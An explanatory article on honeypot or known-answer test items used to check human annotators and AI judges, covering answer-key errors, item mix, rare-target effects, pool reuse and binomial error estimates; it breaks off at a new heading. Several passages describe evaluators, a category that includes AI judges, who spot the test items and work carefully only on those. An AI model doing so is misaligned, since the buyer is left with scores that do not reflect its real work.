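# Honeypot tasks for checking evaluators: what known-answer tests can and cannot guarantee about individual judgements

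## What known-answer test items are and what they are for

A test item is an item with a known answer that the buyer of evaluation work mixes, unannounced, into an evaluator's workload to score her on it. Annotation companies also call it a honeypot, a gold question or a control item. Evaluators label images, transcribe speech, rate content and grade the answers of AI systems, and their judgements are used to train or measure those systems. Some evaluators are people, and others are language models, known as AI judges. Buyers need thousands of judgements and cannot check them all, so test items are a common safeguard.

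Buyers pay for evaluation because they lack the right answers, so they cannot tell which of the judgements they get back are wrong. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes how engineers at Qure.ai, a medical AI company, faced this problem with recordings of calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Callers switched from Portuguese to Changana or Makhuwa mid-sentence, and speech recognition produced a rough draft at best. The company hired three annotators to transcribe the calls, translate them and extract the facts, "precisely because we don't have the answers". If an annotator hears "malaria" where the caller said "measles", no later step corrects the error, and engineers train some models on the wrong word and test others against it.

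Qure.ai's remedy was to put 3 calls with known answers into every batch of 30. Doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator had already annotated those 3. The new annotator handled them blind, like any other call, and software compared her version with theirs. The answers recorded as correct make up the answer key, which can contain mistakes because people write it.

Suppose an evaluator marks 1,000 answers from an AI system as acceptable or unacceptable. These are the live items, whose right answers nobody knows and whose judgements the buyer wants. The buyer has mixed in 50 test items, so the test rate (the share of all the items the evaluator sees that are tests) is 50 out of 1,050, or a little under 5%. The evaluator misses 2 of the 50, an error rate of 4%, and the buyer can observe nothing else about her accuracy. If she errs as often on the live items, about 40 of those judgements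 are wrong, but the buyer doesn't know which ones. The estimate of 40 is also rough, because an evaluator whose true error rate is noticeably higher or lower than 4% could easily miss 2 in 50, and one of the misses may turn out to be a mistake in the answer key.

### Four aims

A buyer may want to use those numbers to measure an evaluator, catch a bad one, deter shirking, or certify one particular judgement. Sellers of annotation software tend to call all of these "quality", but they are different goals.

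Software makers stress the use of known-answer items for measurement. Kili Technology's *Honeypot overview* defines the honeypot score as the level of agreement between a human label and a trusted reference label, which is exactly what the calculation gives. Dataloop's *Create Honeypot Tasks* (2025) goes further and treats the score as a running estimate of the quality of the annotator's work on the raw images, which have no known answers. This inference from one set of items to another is often reasonable, but it depends on conditions that the score cannot confirm.

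Catching a bad evaluator takes much less precision. An evaluator who tossed a coin for every item would miss about 25 of the 50, so 2 misses all but rule out coin-tossing. They do not rule out other kinds of shirking. If the right answer to 48 of the 50 test items were "acceptable", an evaluator who marked everything "acceptable" without reading would also miss 2, which is one reason the make-up of the test set matters. Buyers differ in what they do after a bad score. According to Appen's guide to test questions in its labelling software, a buyer can remove the work of contributors who fall below a set threshold. Masakhane, a community that builds language technology for African languages, advises projects to review what low-scoring annotators have already labelled and exclude it if necessary.

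Deterrence directly affects how evaluators judge the live items. Khan compares it to mystery shopping, where a shop assistant has to treat every customer as a possible inspector because she cannot tell which one is. The score hardly matters for this purpose. The evaluator has to believe that some items are tests, expect a penalty for a bad result, and be unable to tell which items they are. Appen also uses its test questions to teach, which makes them harder to conceal. By default, contributors see the right answer and the reason for it. The "Hide Answer" setting withholds both, so contributors do not find out that they have met a test, but they also learn nothing from it.

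Certification concerns a single judgement, whereas measuring, catching and deterring concern an evaluator or a process. Suppose that one of the 1,000 AI answers gives the dose of a medicine, that the evaluator marked it acceptable, and that somebody is about to act on it. The buyer needs to know whether she was right about that answer. Her score of 48 out of 50 is the same whichever of the 1,000 judgements the buyer asks about, so it cannot show which ones are wrong. Qure.ai had the same problem with the 27 calls in each batch that had no known answer. The known-answer calls are used to grade the annotator, as Khan puts it, but for the rest hers is the only answer, and someone still has to decide whether it is good enough. The company built a separate review for this, in which a reviewer accepts each call or sends it back with comments, and every recording carries a badge reading Gold, Verified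 or Pending.

### Unskilled, careless and dishonest evaluators

Evaluators produce wrong judgements for different reasons. An unskilled evaluator reads the item properly but lacks the knowledge to judge it. A careless one could judge it but does not look closely enough. A dishonest one takes pay for judgements she has not made, for example by clicking at random or by pasting in a chatbot's answer when the buyer is paying for her own. These categories draw on an older typology in *Worker types and personality traits in crowdsourcing relevance labels*, which sorted crowd workers on a 2010 book-search task into five types by their completion times, fraction of useful labels and label accuracy. The three bad types were Spammer, Sloppy and Incompetent.

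Buyers do encounter many such people. Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was meant to have subject experts help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text, according to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarised. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which the company tagged its contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", so it evidently distinguished cheating from low-quality work.

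A test score alone does not distinguish between unskilled, careless and dishonest evaluators. Two evaluators can get the same score when one did not know the subject or was tired and the other was guessing on a few items to save time. The pattern of misses helps somewhat, because an unskilled evaluator should fail mostly on the hard or specialised items, while a careless one will miss easy ones too. The dishonest evaluator is the most difficult for the buyer to deal with, because she has a motive to look for the test items and do honest work only on those.

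### How test items differ from other checks

Buyers have many other ways to check evaluators. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, lists about a dozen, including personality tests and referrals. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) groups the usual ones by whether they act before, during or after the work. What a buyer can learn from each check depends a good deal on this timing.

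Candidates take an entry test before starting the work. Appen calls this test Quiz Mode, and Dataloop calls it a qualification task. It shows whether a candidate can do the job when she knows she is being tested, but not how she will handle the 800th item of the actual work.

An attention check comes during the work, like a test item, but it shows only whether the evaluator is reading. It may instruct her to choose a given option. *Why do you need checks in your study?*, a help page from the research recruitment company Prolific, defines such checks as simple ways to find out who is paying attention to the instructions and how much effort they put into reading. A careful evaluator with no grasp of the subject will pass them all. The human evaluation in *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), a paper on watermarking the documents that AI systems retrieve, hid three checks in each batch: a pair of identical texts,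 a pair of unrelated ones, and an off-topic answer. All five annotators passed all three. Yet where two people rated the same items for naturalness or quality, their agreement was between 0.32 and 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement, which the perfect pass rate did not reveal, is surely a matter of taste, since naturalness has no strict right answer.

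Failing an attention check is not conclusive either. Prolific points out in *Failed attention checks* that real people look for shortcuts and skip whatever seems unnecessary to read, especially when the check looks much like the questions around it. The term "attention check" is also used loosely. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) uses it for questions with known answers about the content of images, one of which paired "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a lady in a white dress. By the definitions used here, those questions are test items, though they are so easy that they test little besides attention.

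Measuring agreement between evaluators requires no answer key. The buyer gives the same live item to several people and compares their answers, which shows where they are inconsistent but not whether they are right. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, liken the classic method of inferring reliability from peer agreement to "a popularity contest for labels", and they warn that a simple majority vote can do badly when most of the workers are inaccurate. Qure.ai rejected agreement checks because they triple the cost of each item compared, and because three people who all mishear the same muffled word agree perfectly. Khan thinks statistics could solve that problem for a buyer with thirty annotators. That is probably too hopeful if the thirty share a bias, because pooling their labels may amplify it, as Braylan and colleagues note. They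 add that a modest number of trusted answers, such as those from honeypots, can improve the pooled result, so the two methods work well together.

In a random re-check, the buyer waits until the evaluator has finished, picks some of her live judgements at random, and has those items judged again by a better method. This shows errors in her real work, and there are no test items for her to spot, but every item picked needs fresh expert work. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*, the manual page of an image-annotation tool, describes both approaches. In the tool's "Ground Truth" mode, which is close to a random re-check, trusted people annotate a random subset of the images in a separate job, and the ordinary jobs stay as they were. In its "Honeypots" mode, the software mixes the subset into the ordinary jobs. The manual generally recommends Ground Truth mode for its flexibility, and Honeypots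 mode for buyers who can get only a few expert answers, since one image can serve as a test in many jobs.

### Present use

Recent projects mostly combine these checks. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a paper on image generators that draw both meanings of an ambiguous word, required crowd workers to score at least 85% on an exam before starting. Each task they then received had a 10% chance of being a honeypot, and wrong answers to honeypots got them blocked. Workers were also blocked if they labelled an image in less than a second, and nobody could do more than 200 tasks a day. These measures are meant to catch and deter bad work, and they would work much the same if nobody ever calculated an error rate from them.

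*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to that of the evaluator with her 1,000 answers. Annotators scored chatbot responses from 0 to 10, and roughly one item in ten was a check. Attention checks tested for careful reading. Gold items, which the researchers had scored beforehand, tested whether the annotator was following the scoring guide, with a tolerance of about one point. Anyone who failed more than two attention checks, or fell outside the tolerance on more than 20% of the gold items, was removed, and other people redid the affected work. An evaluator who misses 2 in 50 would pass comfortably. The study recruited people of varied tastes in order to measure their disagreement, but a gold item with one approved score may exclude a sincere rater with unusual tastes.

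It is hard to establish how widely researchers use such checks. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported anything about how annotators were trained for only 18.7% of the tasks. Studies that used people to evaluate AI models left out quality-control details more often than studies that used people to build datasets. As Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution, researchers may have run checks that they did not report, so a reader of such an evaluation often cannot tell whether there were any.

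### How 50 items can stand for 1,000

CVAT describes its method as statistical, meaning that a small checked portion can be used to estimate the quality of the whole. The portion needs to be chosen at random. Suppose the buyer starts with 1,050 AI answers, draws 50 at random, has experts judge those 50, and puts them back in the pile. Every answer had the same chance of becoming a test item, so the 50 can be harder or easier than the others only by chance. If the buyer picks 50 convenient examples instead, they may be systematically easier or harder than the rest. The number of test items also matters more than their share of the pile. CVAT suggests 100 images out of 2,000, which is 5%, but 8 to 10 out of 30, because 5% of 30 would be one or two images, too few for a reliable estimate.

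Even with a fair draw, the measured error rate depends partly on luck. A different 50 items might have caught none of the evaluator's errors, or five of them. Statisticians therefore report a range with a confidence level. "95% confidence" means that the method used to calculate the range would capture the true error rate in about 95 of every 100 such draws. With only 50 test items, the range around 4% is wide.

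Both ideas depend on exchangeability, which means that the buyer could swap test items for live ones without changing how the evaluator handles them or how often she errs. The two sets of items can easily differ in kind, as they did in the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract facts from 1,603 papers after scoring it on 41 other papers for which people had agreed the right answers. It matched those answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human annotators matched each other. But open-ended text generation was a topic in 9.8% of the 41 papers and in 44.2% of the 1,603. If the model reads such papers less accurately than others, its accuracy on the full set is lower than the test suggested, and no one could tell this from the test score. Even when the test items are drawn fairly, exchangeability fails if the evaluator works out which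 50 items are tests and takes more care over them than over the 1,000 live ones.

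## Writing the test items and mixing them into the work

The buyer determines much of what an evaluator's score can mean before the evaluation begins. Somebody has to supply the right answers to the evaluator's 50 test items, and the buyer has to choose which errors the items contain, how many should be judged "acceptable", how often they appear in the work and how often to reuse each one. A choice that helps train evaluators or keep them alert can make the items unreliable as a measurement.

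### Where the known answers come from

The most direct way to get test items is to have an expert judge 50 answers that the buyer draws at random from the pile. But when errors are rare, a random draw contains few of them. If 5% of the AI's answers are unacceptable, 50 random ones will include two or three bad answers on average, and about one draw in thirteen will include none. Such a set tests fairly well whether the evaluator rejects good answers, but hardly tests whether she catches bad ones.

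Past work is a cheaper source of test items. When many evaluators have judged the same item and nearly all agree, the buyer can adopt their answer as the key. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, proposed automating the production of known-answer tasks through adaptive exploration, in which software decides what to ask next based on the answers so far. They supported the proposal with initial experiments in a simplified model. However, items that people agree on tend to be easy, and the hard ones that people disagreed on never enter the test set. An evaluator's score on agreed items is therefore probably higher than her accuracy across all items.

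The buyer can also make a test item by damaging a good answer. For example, changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a correct answer about a medicine makes the right verdict "unacceptable", and no expert has to judge the answer from scratch. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011) built a quality-control method on this idea in *Programmatic Gold*. They took items with known right answers, added a known type of error to each, and stored the altered items with their new right answers.

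CrowdFlower, the labour platform where several of these researchers worked, also used test items to teach workers and exclude those who failed. Better work on such a platform may come from the teaching and the exclusions, so it does not show how precisely a test score measures any one worker.

### Which errors to plant

An altered item tests only for the error that somebody put into it. A sensible buyer starts by reading a sample of finished judgements and listing what evaluators overlook, then adds the errors that would do the most harm. The two lists can differ a lot, since evaluators may overlook harmless clumsy wording every day but see a dangerous wrong dose only once a month.

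The results on planted errors do not give an overall error rate, because the AI's natural mistakes occur in different proportions and are often subtler. Alterations can also leave traces. An answer that recommends "50 mg" and then tells the patient to take one 5 mg tablet contradicts itself, so an evaluator can reject it without knowing anything about the medicine. Sometimes the altered wording is also acceptable, which makes the answer key wrong. Someone should read every altered item before it goes out. The buyer should also include undamaged answers on the same subjects, or evaluators may learn that any question about doses contains a planted error.

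### Mistakes in the answer key

If 3% of the key is wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 97%, because she loses marks for correct answers that the key has wrong. The 3% is only an illustration, since figures for the keys of test items are hard to find, but a key with no mistakes would be unusual. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) note in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that even popular datasets used to train and test leading models contain a non-negligible number of wrong labels.

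The effect is large when the evaluator is good. Let *e* be her true error rate on the test items and *k* the share of the key that is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, and her mistakes fall independently of the key's, she disagrees with the key at the rate

*m* = *e*(1 − *k*) + *k*(1 − *e*).

The first term covers items that only she gets wrong, and the second covers items that only the key gets wrong. Where both are wrong they agree, and the software marks her correct. If the key is wrong on 3% of items, an evaluator who errs on 4% will appear to err on 6.8%, and a measured rate of 4% would correspond to a true rate of only about 1.1%. With 50 items and a 3% chance of a mistake in each, there is a 78% chance that the key contains at least one mistake. Before the buyer holds the evaluator's 2 misses against her, somebody should reread those two items, which takes a few minutes.

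The assumption that the expert and the evaluator make errors independently may not hold. They may share a misconception, or the same misleading sentence may fool both of them. When they agree on a wrong answer, the error in the answer key makes the evaluator look more accurate than she is.

The surest way to find mistakes is to have a second expert judge the test items without seeing the first expert's answers. If each expert errs independently on 3% of two-choice items, they will disagree on about 5.8% of them, or three or four items in a pool of 60. A third person can settle the disagreements. Both experts would be wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand, but the real figure will be higher because some items are misleading to everybody.

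Once the items are in use, evaluators' answers provide another check on them. Suppose 20 evaluators, each with an error rate of about 4%, have judged the same test item. One miss would be normal. If 12 miss it, either the key is wrong, the item has two defensible answers, or it is unusually hard. The buyer should ask an expert to review the item rather than assume the majority is right, since a hard item that most people fail may be the most useful one in the set. Deleting every item that evaluators fail would raise scores without improving anyone's work. This check cannot find a wrong key that evaluators agree with.

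Evaluators who see the recorded answer can object to it, and they will sometimes be right. Showing them the answer also reveals which item was the test, so a buyer who accepts objections during the work needs more test items.

### Certain answers in the live format

An evaluator can disagree with the answer key without either being wrong. *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (2020) describes the usual assumption of one right answer as an implicit denial of ambiguity, which is acceptable in arithmetic but a problem in tasks that involve understanding language. Judging AI answers involves understanding language too.

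Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derived two criteria for test items from a mathematical model of how a company can get careful work from annotators it cannot watch. The answer to a test item should be certain, because if thoughtful people would split evenly between two responses, the company cannot tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. Test items should also have the same format as the live items and come from the same distribution, so that annotators treat both alike.

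To find items whose answers are certain, the researchers used a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The model gives a probability *p* that people prefer the first response, and the item's certainty is 2 × |½ − *p*|. This is 0 when *p* is ½ and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. The company ranks all its items by certainty and keeps the highest. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the items in the top tenth by certainty. They suggest that experts then review the candidates.

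They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of AI responses and picked the safer response from each. Two of the nine pairs were test items. For 45 people, these were ordinary pairs chosen because the right answer was certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select, which turned the items into attention checks. Everyone knew that a bonus depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions. The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs between people who got both test items right and people who missed at least one.

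| Test items | Both right | At least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary pairs separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, as one would expect, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the two gaps is about four points, or less than a third of a question per person on seven questions. With only two test items, someone clicking at random would pass one time in four.

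The two criteria also conflict. An item on which a reward model is almost certain is usually easy, so a set chosen for certainty will be easier than the live work even when the format is identical. This mattered little in the experiment because the researchers had also filtered the other seven pairs for fairly clear answers. A buyer with 1,000 AI answers that haven't been filtered this way may be able to tell from the most certain items whether an evaluator is paying attention, but her score on them will probably understate how often she errs on the rest. The problem may be worse with an AI judge, because the items that were easy for the reward model could also be easy for the judge.

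A better compromise is to draw items at random, have experts judge them, and discard only those on which the experts cannot agree. The buyer should record the number discarded. If the experts could not agree on 8 of 58 items, the remaining 50 represent only live work that has a settled answer, and about 14% of the 1,000 live answers fall outside that group.

### What is testable when no answer is right

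Liu and colleagues would leave out, for example, a pair of respectable short histories of the bed, neither clearly better. No test item can show whether an evaluator prefers the right one. A buyer can still test many things related to such a judgement.

Most subjective tasks have some objective parts. A response may break an explicit rule in the scoring guide, answer a different question, or state a false date, and any evaluator should notice, whatever their taste. The buyer can also create a test item by damaging a response. If the buyer deletes half the paragraphs from a history of the bed, or puts the Industrial Revolution before ancient Egypt, an evaluator should prefer the intact version whatever she thinks of its style. For numerical ratings, the answer key can be a range instead of a single score, as in the study by Zou and colleagues, which used a tolerance of about one point. The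 range has to be wide enough to admit unusual but sincere raters, but widening it also lets more careless raters through.

The buyer can also show the same item twice, hundreds of items apart, and see whether the evaluator repeats her rating. This checks consistency, but someone who always answers "7" would pass, so the buyer also needs to include items that call for different ratings.

Choosing and training the evaluators well may work better. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* reports a controlled experiment on subjective labelling tasks (N = 68,000). Screening people for the relevant cognitive abilities and teaching them how researchers code qualitative material clearly outperformed the control and baseline conditions. In some cases it also produced more accurate labels than the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Known-answer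 items are still useful in such a project, mostly for screening and training.

### An even mix of answers or a matching one

An evaluator who marks everything "acceptable" scores 50% on a test set of 25 good and 25 bad items, but would score 96% if 48 of the 50 items were good. This is a strong argument for an even mix. The argument for matching the mix in the live work, which underlies the second criterion of Liu and colleagues, is that the score then applies directly to that work.

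Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested the question on real workers by running five versions of a job side by side, identical except for the mix of right answers among the known-answer items. Workers labelled product search results as "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". In the set used to measure accuracy, 82.67% of the results were "Not Matching". Of the 255 workers who came to the task, 116 passed an initial training round of 20 known-answer items. They then saw five more known-answer items for every 20 live ones, and whenever they got one wrong, the software showed them the right answer and the reason.

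| "Not Matching" among known-answer items | Workers who passed training | Average accuracy of a single worker |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 18 | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 25 | 74.9% |
| 56% | 37 | 76.3% |
| 84% | 17 | 79.0% |

Individual workers were most accurate when the known-answer items matched the live mix. A majority vote over five trusted judgements per item was most accurate with the most even mix, scoring 87.67% against 85% with the matching one. This is probably because workers who had learned to expect "Not Matching" leaned towards it. Each of them was right more often, because that label was usually correct, but they tended to make the same mistakes, and a vote cannot cancel mistakes that the voters share. A worker who always answered "Not Matching" would have scored 82.67%, higher than all five averages for individual workers, so plain accuracy was a poor measure of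 skill on this task.

The pooled result deserves some caution because it comes from one run of each version. The percentages fit a set of 600 search results, which would make the even mix's advantage 16 results. The best mix was also not even across all four labels, since it contained 7.3% "Off Topic" and no "Spam". Le and colleagues mention that earlier runs of similar tasks were about 80% "Matching", so returning workers may have brought expectations from those runs.

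These findings conflict with the advice to match the live mix only if the same items must both teach and measure, as they did on CrowdFlower. A buyer can use separate items for each purpose. The evaluator trains on a practice set that has about as many good answers as bad ones and includes every kind of error, and she gets an explanation after each mistake. Her practice results do not count towards her error rate. To measure that rate, the buyer hides other items in the live work and gives no feedback on them. These items should match the live mix as closely as possible.

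Training items do not have to be hidden. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested openly marked known-answer items in jobs where the amount of work per item varies, such as drawing a box around every object in a picture. Refined versions of this approach made the boxes 7% more accurate than the baseline. Openly marked items can show an evaluator how much effort the buyer expects, but they cannot measure how much effort she makes when she thinks nobody is checking.

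A measurement set that strictly matches the live work has the same drawback as a random draw. If a tenth of the AI answers are unacceptable, a matching set of 50 contains five bad ones. If both of the evaluator's 2 misses are among those five, she let through 40% of the bad answers, but five items are far too few to establish that rate. The buyer may therefore add extra bad answers, score good and bad answers separately, and later weight each result by that group's share of the live work. With the extra bad answers included, a raw score such as 48 out of 50 no longer estimates her live error rate.

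### Rare errors and vigilance

The mix of answers also changes how well people search. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, where people have to say whether a picture contains a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered displays for tools. They missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of displays, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. Adding other, more common targets did not solve the problem.

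The same thing happens to professionals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* summarises a screening study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. A buyer who tests an evaluator in a separate session full of bad answers is likely to overestimate how well she will do in ordinary work.

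Airports deliberately make targets more common through threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives several reasons for doing this: screeners see threats more often, they get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and their employer can measure their performance. A screener who spots a projected threat learns at once that it was artificial. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

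Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such insertions help people find real targets. Students searched 250 real displays of L-shaped figures for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of the displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback. Students found more of the real targets in this condition, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment, 160 people searched for both T and O. When every inserted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the insertions drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the common inserted target, but did not make them inspect more of the display. A final experiment suggested that the improvement came from targets seeming more frequent, and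 not from feedback alone.

Very rare kinds of error are easy to miss even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If every altered AI answer in the test set contains a wrong number, the evaluator may become good at checking numbers but still miss invented quotations.

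Researchers disagree about how much insertions help and what harm they do. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. False alarms also rose, which suggests that people had become more willing to say "yes", whether or not they had also become better at looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image, although that is a demanding comparison. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. All these studies used pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to checking an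 AI's answer for a subtle falsehood.

If this effect carries over at all, test items change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 live answers are unacceptable and the buyer adds 50 test items, half of them unacceptable. The evaluator now sees 35 unacceptable answers in 1,050, or 3.3%, up from 1%. She may well catch more of the original 10, which benefits the buyer. But her score measures her work with the test items present, and she may start to miss more if the buyer later removes them to save money.

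### How thickly to spread the test items

Qure.ai used a test rate of 10%, and Le and colleagues used 5 test items in every 25, or 20%. The buyer pays for every test judgement but gets no new label from it. Adding 50 test items to 1,000 live judgements therefore raises the cost by 5%, and a test rate of 20%, which is one test item for every four live ones, raises it by 25%.

When the work is split among many people, it is better to decide how many test judgements each evaluator needs and calculate the test rate from that than to start with a percentage. If 20 evaluators mark 50 live answers each at a test rate of 5%, each sees only two or three test items, and the buyer learns almost nothing about any one of them. If each evaluator does little work, the required rate may be impractically high. The buyer can then have fewer people do more work each, or stop scoring individuals and check the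 pooled output.

The test rate matters more for catching lapses. Suppose a tired evaluator stops reading for 30 items in a row. If test items are placed at random and make up just under 5% of the work, there is a 23% chance that the stretch contains none. At 10% the chance is about 4%, and at 20% it is roughly one in 800.

Test items should be spread unpredictably across the whole shift. Many buyers put more of them near the beginning, which stops a bad evaluator before she has done much damage but gives little evidence about her 900th item. Placing one test item at a random position in every block of 21 guarantees coverage, but an evaluator who knows the rule and recognises a test item at position 3 can relax for the remaining 18 items in the block. Fully random placement avoids this but leaves some long gaps between test items.

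### Pool size and retirement

The 50 test items that an evaluator meets usually come from a larger stock, the pool. Suppose it contains 60 items and the software picks one at random each time a test is due, without checking whether she has seen it. The expected number of different items in *n* draws from a pool of *N* is

*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*).

Drawing 50 times from a pool of 60 items gives about 34 different items and 16 repeats. An evaluator who remembers an item will probably give the same answer again, right or wrong, so the buyer has about 34 pieces of evidence about her, not 50. She also has about 16 chances to notice that supposedly new work contains an item she has already seen. With 600 items in the pool, the expected number of repeats falls to about two.

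Software that records which items each evaluator has seen can avoid repeats within one batch, but it cannot help much with the next. If an evaluator has judged 50 different items from a pool of 60, only 10 are new to her, so a second set of 50 must repeat at least 40. Other evaluators also see the same items, and people who work on the same job may talk. If 20 people judge 50 test items each, the software shows each of the 60 items about 17 times. Oleson and colleagues recorded workers learning the items. To avoid this risk, Le and colleagues used only known-answer items that had never appeared on any crowdsourcing platform.

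A buyer can watch for leaked answers by tracking results for each test item. If evaluators used to get an item right 80% of the time and now get it right 98% of the time, while their results on newly written items of the same kind have stayed at 80%, the answer has probably spread among them. The buyer should then stop using the item for measurement, but can still use it in training. The same applies to any item whose answer an evaluator has been shown.

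Items go out of date too. When the AI system behind the 1,000 answers is updated, it may stop making the arithmetic slips that half the test items contain and start inventing sources. Facts in the key may also change, as when a health agency revises a recommended dose. It is less clear whether to retire an item that every evaluator gets right. It no longer separates good evaluators from fairly good ones, but it still catches anyone who clicks at random, and a set drawn fairly from the live work should contain plenty of easy items. If the buyer removes them all, the remaining items are harder than the live ones, and an evaluator's measured error rate rises even though her work is no worse.

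## Estimating an evaluator's error rate from the test items

When the evaluator has finished, the buyer knows that she got 48 of 50 test items right. To get from there to how often she errs on work of this kind, the buyer needs a model of how misses arise. The usual choice is the binomial model, which treats every test item as a toss of the same weighted coin. If *e* is her true error rate, the probability of exactly *x* misses in *n* items is

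C(*n*, *x*) × *e*^*x* × (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *x*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* items she misses. An evaluator whose true rate is exactly 4% has a 28% chance of missing 2 in 50. She also has a 13% chance of a clean record and a 14% chance of missing four or more, so the same person can look flawless in one batch and mediocre in the next.

The model assumes that the answer key is right, that one miss does not make another more likely, and that *e* is the same for every item. The last assumption is usually false. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, checked it on seven public collections of two-choice labels. For each worker, they measured the gap in accuracy between items whose right answer was one label and items whose right answer was the other. They then shuffled the right answers among the items 999 times to see how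 large a gap chance would produce. In all seven collections, the real gap was at or near the extreme of the shuffled results. The median gap was 41 percentage points in a set of bird photographs and 6.5 in a set of film reviews.

If the buyer draws the 50 items at random, uneven difficulty alone does not spoil the estimate. Then *e* is the evaluator's average error rate over the whole pile, and it applies only to work with the same mix of easy and hard items.

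Misses that occur together are a bigger problem. Suppose the buyer wrote four of the 50 items to test one rule in the scoring guide, and the evaluator has misread that rule. She will probably miss all four, so they provide little more evidence than one item would. Repeated items have the same effect, so 50 draws from a pool of 60 provide only about as much evidence as 34 different items.

### The interval around 4%

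To get a confidence interval, the buyer finds the values of *e* that make the observed score reasonably likely. The upper limit is the error rate at which an evaluator would miss 2 or fewer items only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which she would miss 2 or more only 2.5% of the time. For 2 misses in 50, the limits are about 0.5% and 13.7%. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. "Exact" means only that the calculation uses the binomial formula itself. The common textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives a range from −1.4% to 9.4% here, even though an error rate can't be negative.

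An evaluator at the bottom of the exact range gets 5 judgements wrong in every thousand, and one at the top gets 137 wrong. Most buyers would want to keep the first and replace the second. More test items narrow the range, but slowly. With 8 misses in 200 items, which is also 4%, the range is 1.7% to 7.7%, so quadrupling the number of items cuts its width by a little over half.

Comparisons between people are just as uncertain. Suppose a colleague misses 5 of her 50 test items. Her measured error rate is 10%, two and a half times the first evaluator's 4%. But if the two were equally accurate and made 7 misses between them, they would split those misses 5 to 2 or more unevenly about 44% of the time.

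### What a clean record shows

An evaluator with no misses has a measured error rate of zero, and nobody should believe it. Her chance of a clean record on *n* items is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an evaluator misses none of 50 test items, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives a quick approximation, in this case 6%. The bound is one-sided because the lower limit is zero when there are no misses. The same method gives an upper bound of 12.1% for 2 misses in 50.

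Low error rates take many tests to establish. Showing that an evaluator errs on less than 1% of items takes 299 tests without a miss, and showing less than 0.1% takes 2,995. If the buyer mixes in one test item for every 20 live ones, as in the running example, the evaluator will have judged 5,980 live items after 299 tests and 59,900 after 2,995. At a minute per item, 59,900 items take about six months of full-time work. The evaluator also has to be much better than the standard to have a fair chance of meeting it. Someone who errs on 0.5% of items will get through 299 tests without a miss only 22% of the time. After one miss, the buyer needs 473 tests in all to show a rate below 1%.

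Repeats weaken a clean record too. If the 50 tests contained only 34 different items, the bound is 8.4%.

### Two kinds of miss

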